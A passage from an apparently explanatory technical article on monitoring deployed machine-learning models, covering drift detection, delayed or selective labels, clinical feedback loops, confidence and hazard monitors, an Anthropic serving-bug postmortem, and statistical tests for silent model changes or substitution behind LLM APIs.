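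In deployment, the monitor calculates the maximum disagreement for a batch of new cases in the same way. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, it raises an alarm if the result exceeds 90% of the calibration values. Unlike Detectron, an earlier method based on disagreement, it doesn't need the training data or any retraining at this stage. This suits a hospital that may not keep old patient records on the machine that runs the model.

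Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three public datasets where the change was known to harm the model's performance. The table gives the share of batches that triggered an alarm.

| Old data | New data | D3M, 10 cases | D3M, 50 cases | D3M, 200 cases | Detectron, 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart patients in Cleveland and Hungary | Heart patients in Switzerland and Long Beach | 38% | 69% | 99% | 82% |
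| CIFAR-10 photographs | A newly collected set of similar photographs | 40% | 74% | 99% | 83% |
| Lymph-node slides from three hospitals | Slides from another hospital | 89% | 99% | 100% | 96% |

With small batches, the results varied a lot from run to run. The 69% for heart patients has a standard deviation of 33 percentage points over ten runs.

Two of the researchers' choices also make D3M's detection rates look better. First, they counted only runs whose false-alarm rate on held-out data was below 10%, and repeated the experiment until they had ten such runs. As they suggest, a hospital could apply the same check before release. Second, they chose the settings partly by how well D3M detected the deterioration being tested, which a hospital could not do because the change would not have happened yet.

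The researchers used a fourth dataset to test whether D3M ignores harmless changes. It covers more than 200,000 patients at seven hospitals, and the model predicts death within 14 days. The model's performance hardly fell over successive half-years, and D3M raised few alarms, while some other methods raised many. The researchers then trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added a growing share of patients over 85. Performance fell sharply, and D3M detected the change about as well as the best alternatives.

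The theory behind D3M assumes that the correct answer for each input is the same before and after the change, so its guarantee does not cover concept shift.

The guarantee can also fail for a harmful input shift. If the deployed model is poor, plausible alternatives already disagree with it often on the old data. The new cases may then produce no more disagreement than the old ones, and collecting more of them does not help.

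| Method | Change it handles | Change that defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting old labelled cases | Input shift within the range of the old data | Inputs that never occurred before; concept shift |
| Thresholded confidence | Input shifts where errors and low confidence rise together, such as blurred images | Unfamiliar subgroups, in part; concept shift |
| Confidence-based performance estimation | Input shifts that leave the model calibrated | Any shift that spoils calibration |
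| D3M | Harmful input shifts that make plausible models disagree | A poorly fitted model; concept shift |

### Buying a few labels

The alternative is to label only a small share of cases. Pham and colleagues at Concordia University and Ericsson designed a monitor called CDSeer that does this. It sorts a window of recent cases into clusters by similarity, and experts label a sample from the clusters, at most 1% of the window. CDSeer then gives the unlabelled cases the labels of similar labelled ones and trains a second model, the inspector, on the result. It raises an alarm when the deployed model and the inspector start to disagree more often.

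On Ericsson's data, CDSeer had 57.1% higher precision than the leading earlier method and used 99% fewer labels. Its requests for labels came in predictable batches, so experts could plan their work.

Labelling 1% of cases is enough only if those labels are spread to similar cases. In a window of 10,000 cases, 1% is 100 labels, and by the formula above, the smallest fall from 90% that 100 labels can detect is to about 82%. But spreading labels assumes that similar cases have the same outcome. That is plausible for a router that is either working or failing. It is a poor assumption for the hospital, where 16 of 100 patients with the same readings deteriorate, so one patient's label is weak evidence about the other 99.

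### Labels that arrive late

The total delay is the time to collect enough labels plus the time each label takes to arrive. If a lender learns after a year whether a borrower has repaid, and then checks 50 loans a week, it needs 57 weeks to notice a fall from 90% to 85%. Cardholders report fraud after days or weeks, and some clinical outcomes take years. Solozobov adds that banks must validate any change to their software, so confirming a suspected problem can take six months or longer.

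Late labels can also bias the monitor, because good and bad outcomes may arrive at different speeds. Among patients the hospital scored in the past 24 hours, only those who have already deteriorated have a label, because the 24 hours aren't up for the rest. If the monitor used every available label, the measured deterioration rate would be 100%. Card fraud has the opposite bias, because a transaction counts as genuine until someone complains, so recent weeks always appear to have less fraud than they did. Counting a case only after its full waiting period has passed corrects both biases but delays the estimate.

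Monitoring early, partial outcomes can reveal some changes sooner than waiting for full outcomes. Sanderink tested this in a simulation on past prices, using her stock rankings, which predict 20 trading days ahead. A running sum of the rankings' success over a shorter period raised the alarm a median of 25 trading days earlier than a slow average of the full results. Similarly, a lender could monitor missed payments in the first three months, and a hospital could monitor transfers to intensive care within six hours. However, partial outcomes differ from full ones, so they can miss some changes. If a virus makes patients collapse on the second day rather than the first, the six-hour signal will miss it.

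### Labels that exist only for some cases

A lender learns whether an applicant will repay only if it grants the loan. Suppose 1,000 people apply, the model accepts 700, and 35 of them default. The lender can measure the 5% default rate among accepted applicants, but it has no outcomes for the 300 the model refused. If 90 of those 300 would have defaulted, the model wrongly refused 210 people. If the economy improves and only 30 would have defaulted, it wrongly refused 270, but the lender's records are the same in both cases.

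Medical researchers have known this problem for decades as verification bias. Doctors order biopsies mainly for patients whose first test was positive, so few patients with a negative test learn whether it was right. Collecting more labels in the same way doesn't correct the bias, because the cases without labels differ systematically from those with them.

A lender can estimate how many refused applicants would have defaulted by granting some of them loans at random. If it accepts 15 of 300 refused applicants by lot, each represents 20 people. If five of the 15 default, the lender would estimate about 100 defaults among the 300. This estimate is unbiased, but its standard error is nearly 40, and the lender loses money on the bad loans. Without a lottery, the lender can weight cases by the inverse of their chance of selection, but this works only if every kind of applicant has some chance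 of a loan and the lender knows that chance.

### Labels that the prediction changes

Acting on a prediction can change the outcome. Suppose a model pages a nurse about 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without extra treatment. The treatment saves half of them, so only 20 deteriorate. Judged by the recorded outcomes, 20% of the pages were correct, but the right figure is 40%. Better treatment therefore makes the model appear worse. A model retrained on these records would learn that such patients are fairly safe and might stop paging for them.

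Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, cite TREWS, a sepsis alert that led clinicians to order antibiotics sooner and more often. Clinicians' response also depended on their earlier experience with the alert, so the distortion can grow or shrink as their trust changes, even if the patients and the model stay the same.

Counting only patients who did not receive the extra treatment, to correct this bias, creates another one. In the example below, a high score means the model predicts that the patient will deteriorate, and a low score means it predicts that the patient won't. Without the extra treatment, 40% of high-score patients and 2% of low-score patients deteriorate, so the model is wrong for 60% of high-score patients and 2% of low-score patients.

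| | Untreated patients, low score | Untreated patients, high score | Wrong predictions | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 900 | 100 | 18 + 60 | 7.8% |
| Second year, doctors treat more high-score patients | 900 | 20 | 18 + 12 | 3.3% |

The error rate has more than halved, though the model is exactly as good as before. This apparent improvement could easily hide a real deterioration in the second year.

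Feng and colleagues propose comparing patients with the same score. Among untreated patients with a high score, 40% deteriorate in each of the two years, and a change in that rate would be a reason for alarm. They prove that such a monitor maintains its false-alarm rate if either of two conditions holds.

The first condition is that, among patients with the same score, the choice of treatment is unrelated to what would happen without it. Doctors often break this condition because they base treatment partly on signs of illness that the inputs don't record. If those signs are recorded elsewhere, the monitor can compare patients who match on them as well as on the score.

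The second condition allows doctors to have such private knowledge as long as its effect stays constant. Suppose the true risk at a certain score is 40%, but doctors pick out the sickest patients for treatment, so only 30% of the untreated ones deteriorate. If the untreated rate rises to 45% and the gap stays at 10 points, the true risk has risen to 55%. The monitor underestimates the risk by 10 points both times but measures the 15-point rise correctly. If doctors meanwhile get better at picking out the sickest patients, the gap widens and the monitor underestimates the rise too.

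Their monitor keeps a running sum of the differences between outcomes and the risks expected at each score, and compares it with a limit that it recalculates as cases arrive. The limit keeps the chance of any false alarm during the whole monitoring period below a chosen level. If the hospital updates the model during that period, it must use separate cases for updating and for monitoring. The researchers applied the method to a model that predicts nausea after surgery. The monitor raised an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic when the model stayed fixed, while a continually retrained version remained well calibrated.

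No method of this kind helps if doctors treat every patient with a high score, because no untreated high-scoring patients are left to count. Randomising treatment would leave some untreated. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, consider a model that predicts unplanned returns to hospital within 30 days. The clinician can book a follow-up appointment within five days or discharge the patient without one. A hospital might reasonably make this choice at random for some patients, but it could hardly do the same with antibiotics for suspected sepsis.

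The same paper compares three rules for what to monitor. The first requires the share of correct predictions to stay above a limit, separately for positive and negative predictions. It is the easiest to explain, but good results in one group can offset bad results in another. The second applies the limit to each of several chosen groups, and needs more data to set the limits and to allow for the extra tests. The third requires the predicted risk not to be too extreme for any group at all. It can react fastest, but an alarm may concern a very small group or a flaw that the model had from the start.

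The timing of a prediction also matters. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 10:00 and orders a lactate test. The result raises the model's score at 11:00, and the patient goes to intensive care at 15:00. In the records, the model appears to have given four hours' warning, but the doctor suspected sepsis an hour before the score rose. To measure what the model contributes, the hospital should count only scores from before the first sign that a clinician had acted, such as an order for a lactate test, a blood culture or antibiotics. This excludes scores that reflect what a clinician already suspected, but it does not remove the effect of treatment on the outcomes.

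### Error rates that mislead

Even when labels arrive promptly, complete and unaltered, a model's error rate is only loosely linked to concept shift. Hinder and colleagues report that the strength of the link depends heavily on the type of model and the setting. They accept the error rate as a guide to when to update a model, but consider it unsuitable in general for monitoring what has changed.

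A model's error rate can rise without concept shift. Suppose a model is wrong about 5% of routine patients and 20% of complicated ones. If complicated patients rise from 20% to 50% of the ward, the error rate rises from 8% to 12.5%, even though each kind of patient has the same risk as before.

Monitoring the error rate can also miss a shift that replaces missed cases with an equal number of false positives. The error rate sometimes changes even when the model's answers need no correction. Suppose a model answers only yes or no, and the risk for a group of patients falls from 30% to 20%. "No" is the more accurate answer both before and after the shift, so retraining would not change it, yet the error rate for these patients falls from 30% to 20%. If the model reported a probability, the same shift would make its old answer of 0.30 wrong.

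*On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning* (2022) distinguishes, in general terms, a change in P(Y|X) from a change in which model is best. It shows that the two coincide only if the class of models is flexible enough to follow any change and the measure of error is lower for models that do. A yes-or-no error rate fails the second condition in the example above.

Reweighting the old labelled cases to match the new mix of patients can help show whether a rise in the error rate comes from that mix or from a change in P(Y|X). Complicated patients now make up half the ward, so at the old error rates the overall rate would be 12.5%. If the new labels show a rate of about 12.5%, the change in mix is enough to explain the rise. If they show 18%, the model is doing worse within the groups, and P(Y|X) has probably changed, unless the two groups are so broad that each now contains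 harder cases than before.

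## Errors of the model itself, and unannounced changes to it

A model can give a wrong answer even when the instruments work and the world is as it was in training. The invented hospital's model, for example, has always understated young patients' risk. A 24-year-old with early sepsis and normal blood pressure gets a score of 0.03, and the system pages nobody. Monitoring has to check the predictions themselves to find this error, because comparing this month's data with last year's can't reveal an error that both contain.

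A different problem arises when a component that used to work well changes. A supplier may update it, compress it to save money, move it to new hardware, or introduce a bug in the software that runs it. Comparing the component's current answers with its past ones works well for detecting such changes, provided that the inputs are the same.

### Monitors that judge one prediction

The simplest monitor uses the model's own confidence. A classifier computes a number called a logit for each class, say 4 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "ship". The softmax function raises *e* to the power of each logit, giving 54.6, 2.7 and 1, then divides each result by their sum to get probabilities of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. The monitor rejects the prediction if the highest probability is below a threshold such as 80%.

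A related monitor, the energy score, is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits, which is 4.07 here. Lowering every logit by 3 would leave the probabilities unchanged but reduce the score to 1.07. The energy score therefore falls when the evidence for every class is weaker, even if the highest probability stays the same.

Neither score detects errors that a model makes with high confidence. In their survey *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (2021), Rahman, Corke and Dayoub note that neural networks often make such errors on data unlike their training data.

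An ensemble is a group of models, usually trained on the same data from different random starting points. If five networks put the probability that a road sign is a stop sign at 0.95, 0.91, 0.40, 0.88 and 0.35, their disagreement means the answer is probably unreliable. Rahman and colleagues report that ensembles have repeatedly done well in comparisons of uncertainty estimates. But networks trained on the same data can learn the same mistake and so agree on the wrong answer. Running five networks also takes about five times as much computation as running one.

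Other monitors use the network's features, the numbers that its last hidden layer passes to the output, to measure how far a case lies from the training data. One fits a normal distribution to the features of each class and calculates the Mahalanobis distance from the new case to the nearest class. It misses an error if the case lies near the centre of the wrong class.

Activation-pattern monitors record which internal values occurred in training. One of them, Outside-the-Box, stores the smallest box that contains the training features for each class. If one feature ranged from 0.2 to 3.1 for training images of cats, the monitor rejects a prediction of "cat" when that feature is 3.4. It accepts a wrong prediction if every feature is inside the box for the predicted class.

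*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a more specific check on internal features. The check discards a prediction if the features that the output has been shown to rely on are absent. It is meant to catch confident predictions made for the wrong reasons on images that look valid. It could still accept a prediction when the network detects the right features but estimates the aircraft's position incorrectly.

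Probably none of these monitors would raise an alarm for the hospital's 24-year-old. The training records contain many patients with normal blood pressure and a slightly fast pulse, and nearly all of them recovered. The model's low score is therefore confident, the other models in an ensemble would give similar scores, and the patient's features would be within the usual ranges and close to those of other patients. The monitors also can't reveal a pure concept shift, by Sanderink's theorem, because their scores depend only on the input.

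Detecting a confident error on a familiar input requires information that the model did not use. Rahman and colleagues describe auxiliary networks trained on labelled examples of the main network's successes and failures. With enough records of young patients the model missed, such a network could learn to flag similar cases, although the hospital might do better to use those records to correct the model.

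Monitors can also look for inconsistencies between two cameras, between a camera and a laser scanner, or between successive video frames. If a detector finds a pedestrian in frames 1 to 4 and in frame 6, it probably missed the same pedestrian in frame 5. Comparing frames cannot reveal a pedestrian whom the detector misses in every frame.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Many single-prediction monitors were designed to detect out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the training data. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that researchers should instead judge monitors by the wrong answers they catch. One of its examples is a classifier that is 93.7% accurate on the CIFAR-10 test photographs. Brightening the photographs by a factor of three lowers its accuracy to 55.2%. For 10,000 original and 10,000 brightened photographs,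 those rates give the following counts.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original photograph (familiar) | 9,370 | 630 |
| Brightened photograph (unfamiliar) | 5,520 | 4,480 |

A perfect detector of unfamiliar photographs would reject everything in the second row. It would catch 4,480 of the 5,110 errors, or 88%, but would also discard 5,520 correct answers. It would miss all 630 errors on familiar photographs.

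The 88% depends on half of the photographs being unfamiliar. If only 100 in 10,000 were brightened, the model would make about 45 errors on them and 624 on the other 9,900. The same perfect detector would catch only 7% of all errors. A monitor can therefore do well in a balanced test and catch few of the errors in ordinary use.

Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar images in 54 combinations of a network and an image set. In 18 of these, the unfamiliar images belonged to classes the network had never learned, so it misclassified all of them and the detector was right to reject them. The median share of errors caught was still below 93%. The shares were lower for images altered by blur, brightness or pixelation and for adversarial attacks, which are small changes chosen to cause errors.

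They also compared six real monitors and found that the ranking depended on the goal. Outside-the-Box caught the largest share of errors but was not notably better at detecting unfamiliar images. The other five monitors used the threshold that gave the best F1 score, which a team can find only if it already knows which cases the monitor should reject. The results are therefore more useful for comparing the monitors than for predicting how well they would perform in deployment.

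Guérin and colleagues improved a simple version of Outside-the-Box with little effort by leaving misclassified training images out of the monitor's reference data. Such images are often outliers that stretch the monitor's boxes, and one of the networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. After the change, the average share of errors caught rose from 0.75 to 0.77, and the share of rejections that were correct stayed at about 0.68.

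Later work has adopted their definition. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) counts a monitor as good if it rejects wrong answers and accepts right ones, whether or not the input is familiar. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies the distinction to aircraft that use cameras to land. It defines a model's scope as the inputs on which the model is acceptably accurate, so someone must decide how many metres of error are acceptable in a position estimate.

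Detecting unfamiliar inputs is still useful because a test set cannot contain every kind of input that will cause errors after deployment. Guérin and colleagues themselves recommend including unfamiliar inputs in tests of error detection.

### Monitors that predict a hazard

A wrong answer doesn't always cause harm. If a self-driving car mistakes a horse-drawn carriage for a truck, it may still keep a safe distance. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (Sharifi, Stocco and Briand, 2024) uses this example to argue for monitoring the safety of the whole system.

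In their main case, a neural network steers a taxiing aircraft by estimating its distance from the runway centreline. The aircraft must stay within 5 metres of the line. The safety metric at time t is

y_t = |actual distance from the centreline| − 5 m

When the aircraft is 3.2 metres from the line, the metric is −1.8, and at zero or above the aircraft has broken the requirement. A second model forecasts the metric over the next three seconds, using the metric's recent values, the steering network's recent outputs and fixed conditions such as cloud cover. The forecast is a probability distribution, so an engineer can base the alarm on a pessimistic value. If the median forecast is −0.8 metres but the 97.5th percentile is +0.1, a monitor that uses the 97.5th percentile raises the alarm.

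Sharifi and colleagues trained and tested four forecasting models on 1,996 simulated aircraft taxi runs, averaging 200 seconds each, and 175 short episodes of simulated driving. The Temporal Fusion Transformer was the most accurate at predicting imminent violations in both cases. In the taxi runs, the typical error of its median forecast was 1.2% of the metric's average size for distance and 37.9% for the aircraft's heading. In the driving episodes, it was 22.6% for the car's distance from the centre of its lane.

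The 1.2% is probably due in part to an easy task. In many runs the aircraft followed an imaginary line more than 5 metres from the real one, and a steady distance is easy to forecast. The driving data are a harder but much smaller test. On them, the DeepAR model, which does not use the steering network's outputs, had the lowest median error, 20.4%, but the Transformer was better at the high percentiles that a monitor set to err on the side of caution would use.

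*Monitor and Recover* (Lin and Lee, 2025) describes a monitor designed to remain reliable when the data shift. It predicts a vehicle's paths and checks them against a rule written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements over time. Suppose the rule is to stay at least 2 metres from every obstacle for the next three seconds. If the closest predicted approach is 2.6 metres, the rule holds with a margin of 0.6 metres. The monitor puts an interval around that margin and raises an alarm if the interval extends below zero.

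Adaptive conformal prediction sets the width of the interval. Suppose the target is that 95% of intervals contain the true margin. After each miss, the method raises its confidence level by one step, which widens the next interval, and after each success it lowers the level by a nineteenth of a step. These adjustments balance only if about one interval in 20 misses, so the long-run miss rate stays near 5% however the data change. Misses can still cluster just after a sudden change.

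The predictor also continues to learn during operation, which keeps the intervals from growing too wide. Lin and Lee report that in simulations with fixed and moving obstacles, the monitor raised timely alarms and had "high recall", meaning that it caught most violations, but they give no figures. They say the method must become more efficient before it can run in real time.

Both monitors respond to danger regardless of its cause. A dirty camera, an unfamiliar runway and a plain model error can all set off the same alarm if they push the aircraft towards the limit. Shifts the system withstands set off no alarm, which matters because people learn to ignore alarms that are often needless. Neither monitor needs the model's training data or internal values, which a supplier may refuse to share.

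A monitor that forecasts a car's position can give less warning than one that checks its camera images. Suppose a car drifts from the centre of its lane at half a metre per second and reaches the limit of 5 metres after ten seconds. A monitor with a perfect three-second forecast raises the alarm after seven seconds, when the car is already 3.5 metres off centre. If thick fog caused the drift, a monitor on the camera images could have raised the alarm before the drift began. Sharifi and colleagues chose three seconds as the minimum time a person needs to take control at 30 miles per hour, during which the car travels about 40 metres.

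The monitor also needs a reliable measurement of the hazard. Sharifi and colleagues use GPS position to define the aircraft's actual distance from the line. If the GPS were off by 2 metres, an aircraft 5.5 metres from the line could appear to be 3.5 metres away. Some hazards can't be measured in time. When software misses a cancer in a breast X-ray, no measurement available within seconds can show how close the patient is to harm.

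### Checking that the component is the same

The easiest check for a changed component is a version record. If the hospital runs the model on its own computers, it can also calculate a hash, a short code derived from the contents of the model file, and compare it every night. The hash changes if even one parameter changes, but not if someone replaces the numerical library, the processor or the code that prepares the inputs.

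A replayed test covers those changes too. The hospital stores 200 patient records with the scores the approved version gave them, and runs the records through the live system each night. If the model always gives the same score to the same input, the new scores should match the old ones except for tiny rounding differences. If the supplier installs a version that gives lower scores, the hospital can see the difference the next morning. The test needs no labels, and changes in the hospital's patients cannot trigger it because the inputs are fixed.

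Comparing individual answers reveals more than comparing average accuracy. Suppose a supplier compresses a classifier by storing its parameters with fewer digits. The classifier still gets 900 of 1,000 test cases right, but 60 of its answers have changed, 30 from wrong to right and 30 from right to wrong.

A replayed test exercises only the parts of the system that the stored inputs pass through. If the records enter after the laboratory interface, the test cannot detect a fault in that interface. If none of the 200 records belongs to a transplant patient, the test can miss a change that affects only those patients.

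### Three bugs at Anthropic

Replayed tests are harder to use on a large language model, which usually picks each token (a word or part of a word) of its output partly at random. The provider may also run the model on thousands of processors of several types. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how three bugs in the systems that serve the company's Claude models degraded them for weeks.

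| Bug | Began | What went wrong | Requests or models affected | Fix began |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 5 August | Ordinary requests went to servers configured for much longer texts | 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, 16% in the worst hour | 4 September |
| Output corruption | 25 August | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers; syntax errors in code | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 2 September |
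| Token selection | 25–26 August | The most probable next token sometimes dropped out | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 4 September |

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change sent many more requests to the wrong servers. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, its programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Some had this happen repeatedly, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server.

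Anthropic normally checked changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements, spot checks and trial releases to small groups. It concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, which missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The three bugs caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to one cause.

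The small share of affected requests would have made detection difficult even with a good benchmark. Suppose a correctly configured server gets 80% of test questions right and a wrong server gets 70%. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the average falls to 79.92%. By the formula for labelled cases in the previous section, detecting that fall would take about 1.5 million questions. With 16% misrouted, the average falls to 78.4%, and about 3,900 questions would be enough.

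Monitoring needs far fewer cases to detect a fault if it looks for a signal specific to that fault. If the corruption bug put a Thai or Chinese character into one English answer in 1,000, and normal answers to the same prompts never contained one, a sample of 5,000 answers would include about five with such a character. Comparing each request's length with the type of server that handled it could detect a routing error from the first case, without judging the answer.

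The token-selection bug shows why a single replay of a fixed prompt can mislead. Anthropic had installed a workaround for a related fault in December 2024. Its engineers removed the workaround when they thought they had fixed the underlying cause, which exposed a second fault that the workaround had been hiding. This second fault depended on how many requests a processor handled together and on whether debugging tools were switched on, so the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time.

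Anthropic developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working versions from broken ones, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. It also added tests for unexpected characters and began building tools to investigate users' reports without weakening privacy. It replaced a fast approximate calculation used in selecting tokens with an exact one that is slightly less efficient.

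These measures did not prevent a different kind of failure. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to Claude Code between March and April 2026 that made its answers worse but did not affect the underlying model service. Replaying prompts directly to the model would therefore not have detected the problem.

One change, which the company announced to users, lowered the default amount of reasoning. Another was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour away, but a bug made it do so at every later turn, and the tool became forgetful. Internal use and evaluations did not at first reproduce the problems, and a test that always starts a fresh session would never trigger the deletion bug.

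The third change was an instruction to keep answers short. It passed several weeks of internal testing. But when Anthropic later removed instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one showed a 3% drop. The company now runs a broad set of evaluations for every change to these instructions and plans to have more of its staff use the public version of the tool.

### Detecting changes through an API

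Customers can't inspect the provider's servers. They can only send prompts through an API, an interface that lets one program use another, and receive the answers. Most monitors for this situation send the same prompts at two different times and compare the distributions of the answers.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that sends the single letter "x" and requests one token in reply. Some APIs also return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These values vary between identical requests because they depend on the hardware and on the other requests it is handling. The monitor therefore averages each token's value over several requests before and after a possible change, then takes the mean absolute difference across tokens. It sets the threshold for detecting a change by shuffling the requests between the two groups,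 as in the tests on X-rays.

The researchers tested this on 290 versions of five small language models, altered in ways such as extra training, added noise and deleted parameters. Their monitor had an AUROC of 0.915, compared with 0.878 for repeated algebra questions and 0.670 for a method that compares longer answers. The margins of error for the first two figures overlap, so the monitor's clearest advantage is cost. At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a year of hourly checks would cost $0.14 with the monitor, $332 with the algebra questions and $146 with the longer answers.

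They then monitored 189 commercial endpoints (each a model offered by a particular provider) every hour for more than four months. They flagged 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year, and 34 of these involved models whose parameters are public. No provider confirmed a change; two did not reply, and two declined to give details. The rate of false alarms is therefore unknown, though the researchers used a strict threshold of at least 12 standard deviations above the recent average. Because they compared adjacent 24-hour windows, they could miss a change that a provider introduces gradually over weeks.

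The method works only where the API returns log probabilities, and 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, did so. It also uses only the first token, so it may miss a change that makes long answers stop earlier.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, avoid the need for log probabilities by choosing prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely. They use the temperature T, a setting that controls how random the choice of token is. If two tokens' logits differ by Δ, the ratio of their probabilities is

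e^(Δ/T)

Suppose the two logits are equal and a small update separates them by 0.02. At T = 1, the probabilities go from 50% each to 50.5% and 49.5%, which is very hard to detect. At T = 0.01, they go to 88% and 12%, which a few dozen requests would reveal. If one token had led by a wide margin, the model would have returned it every time before and after the update.

The method finds these prompts by sending random inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those that produce more than one answer. For most commercial models, this took fewer than 1,500 requests. The researchers report that the method is comparable in accuracy to log-probability tracking and costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier methods that use only the text of the answers.

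Comparing a model with its own past cannot show a customer whether it was the advertised model from the start. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) instead compares the API with a trusted copy of the advertised model. For each prompt, the test ranks one answer from the API among several from the copy. If the two models are the same, every rank is equally likely, as with conformal p-values. The test can reveal a compressed substitute, but the customer needs a copy of the advertised model to run.

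*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for checking relays, companies that resell access to other firms' models and could secretly substitute cheaper ones. The method requires only access to a trusted provider for comparison. The tester repeatedly asks both services simple questions with a few possible answers, such as a choice of number or colour, because models differ in how often they give each answer. For each question, a statistical test compares the two sets of answers and produces a p-value.

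The Cauchy combination test merges the p-values. With equal weights for J questions, it calculates

C = average of tan[(0.5 − p_j)π]

and converts C back into a single p-value, 0.5 − arctan(C)/π. If five questions give 0.001, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, C is about 63.5 and the combined p-value is 0.005. One clear difference is enough to raise an alarm even if the other four questions reveal nothing.

Miao and colleagues tested all 240 ordered pairs of 16 models and report high detection rates with five questions and 250 requests. An audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models whose costs they analysed. But a changed system prompt or setting could trigger an alarm even when the model is the advertised one, so an alarm alone doesn't show that the model was substituted.

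A relay that sends only some requests to a cheaper model is harder to detect, for the same reason that Anthropic's routing bug would have been hard to detect with a benchmark. A dishonest relay could also recognise the test questions and send only those to the advertised model. Drawing the test questions from a customer's ordinary requests would make them harder to recognise, but the answers would be longer and vary more, so the test would cost more.

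## Changed requirements

A replayed test can show that the hospital's model still gives exactly the scores it gave last year, but those scores may now be wrong for the hospital because it wants something different from them. A changed requirement alters the standard for judging the scores, even if the data stay the same, unlike a drifting sensor or a new virus, which changes the data. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the change is in a decision, a regulation or somebody's opinion. A monitor can't check the new requirement until someone writes it in a form that a program can test.

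Requirements can change in at least five ways.

| Form | Example in the invented hospital | What happens to the data |
|---|---|---|
| Redefined label | The hospital starts to count a move to its new high-dependency unit as deterioration. | Recorded outcomes change, but readings and scores do not. |
| New costs of errors | A shortage of nurses makes every needless page more harmful. | Nothing changes. |
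| Wider scope of use | Bed managers start to use low scores to decide who can go home. | Nothing changes at first. |
| New legal or policy rule | A regulator requires the same minimum sensitivity in every age group. | Nothing changes. |
| Quality nobody had specified | Doctors complain that scores jump up and down from hour to hour. | The jumps were in the data all along. |

The bed managers' decision is easy to overlook because the patients and the scores are the same as the day before. The model was trained on patients whom nurses observed around the clock, so a score of 0.02 means a 2% risk for a patient who stays on the ward. The same patient may be at greater risk at home. Once the managers act on the scores, the hospital may also never learn what happened to the patients it sent home.

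### New costs for the same errors

The paging threshold of 0.15 implies a judgement about costs, whether or not anyone made it deliberately. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, M the cost of a miss and p the patient's risk. Paging costs (1 − p) × F on average, because the page is needless with probability 1 − p. Not paging costs p × M on average. Paging is therefore the cheaper choice when

p > F / (F + M)

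A threshold of 0.15 suits a hospital that considers a miss about 5.7 times as bad as a false alarm. If it considered a miss nine times as bad, the best threshold would be 1/(1 + 9) = 0.10. Suppose the hospital starts at 0.10 and nurses then become scarce. Each false alarm now takes a nurse away from patients who need her, so the hospital decides that a miss is only four times as bad. The best threshold is now 1/(1 + 4) = 0.20.

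In this example, 14 of 100 patients with scores between 0.10 and 0.20 will deteriorate. The table gives the harm from paging and from not paging, with one false alarm as the unit.

| Judgement | Page for all 100 | Page for none |
|---|---|---|
| A miss costs 9 | 86 | 14 × 9 = 126 |
| A miss costs 4 | 86 | 14 × 4 = 56 |

Every page in this range is now unwanted, even those for the 14 patients who deteriorate, because nobody can identify those patients in advance. But the readings, scores, calibration, recorded outcomes, AUROC, and rates of misses and false alarms are all unchanged. A monitor that totals errors weighted by their seriousness would respond, but only after someone had entered the new weights.

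The formula requires calibrated risks, which many models don't provide. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a model that scores patients from 0 to 100, but a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis. A hospital would have to convert such scores into probabilities before deriving a threshold from costs.

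How bad a miss is relative to a false alarm also determines how serious other faults are. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes 100 intensive-care patients, 11 of them with sepsis, and a risk threshold of 10%. A model trained on patients from 2008 to 2010 missed one more septic patient in 2017 to 2019 than in its training period, and raised seven more false alarms. If a miss is as bad as nine false alarms, this decline is equivalent to 16 false alarms, mostly because of the miss. If a miss is only as bad as four, the total is 11, mostly because of the additional false alarms.

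### The same scores under three definitions of sepsis

Dutta and colleagues studied version 2 of the Early Detection of Sepsis Model, made by the health-records company Epic. They ran it at nine hospitals in 2024 without showing clinicians the scores, so the scores could not influence treatment. They then compared the same predictions, from 198,494 hospital visits, with three definitions of sepsis that are in use.

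The AUPRC in the table summarises what proportion of alerts are correct at each level of sensitivity. Random guessing gives a value equal to the share of visits with sepsis, and a perfect model gives 1.

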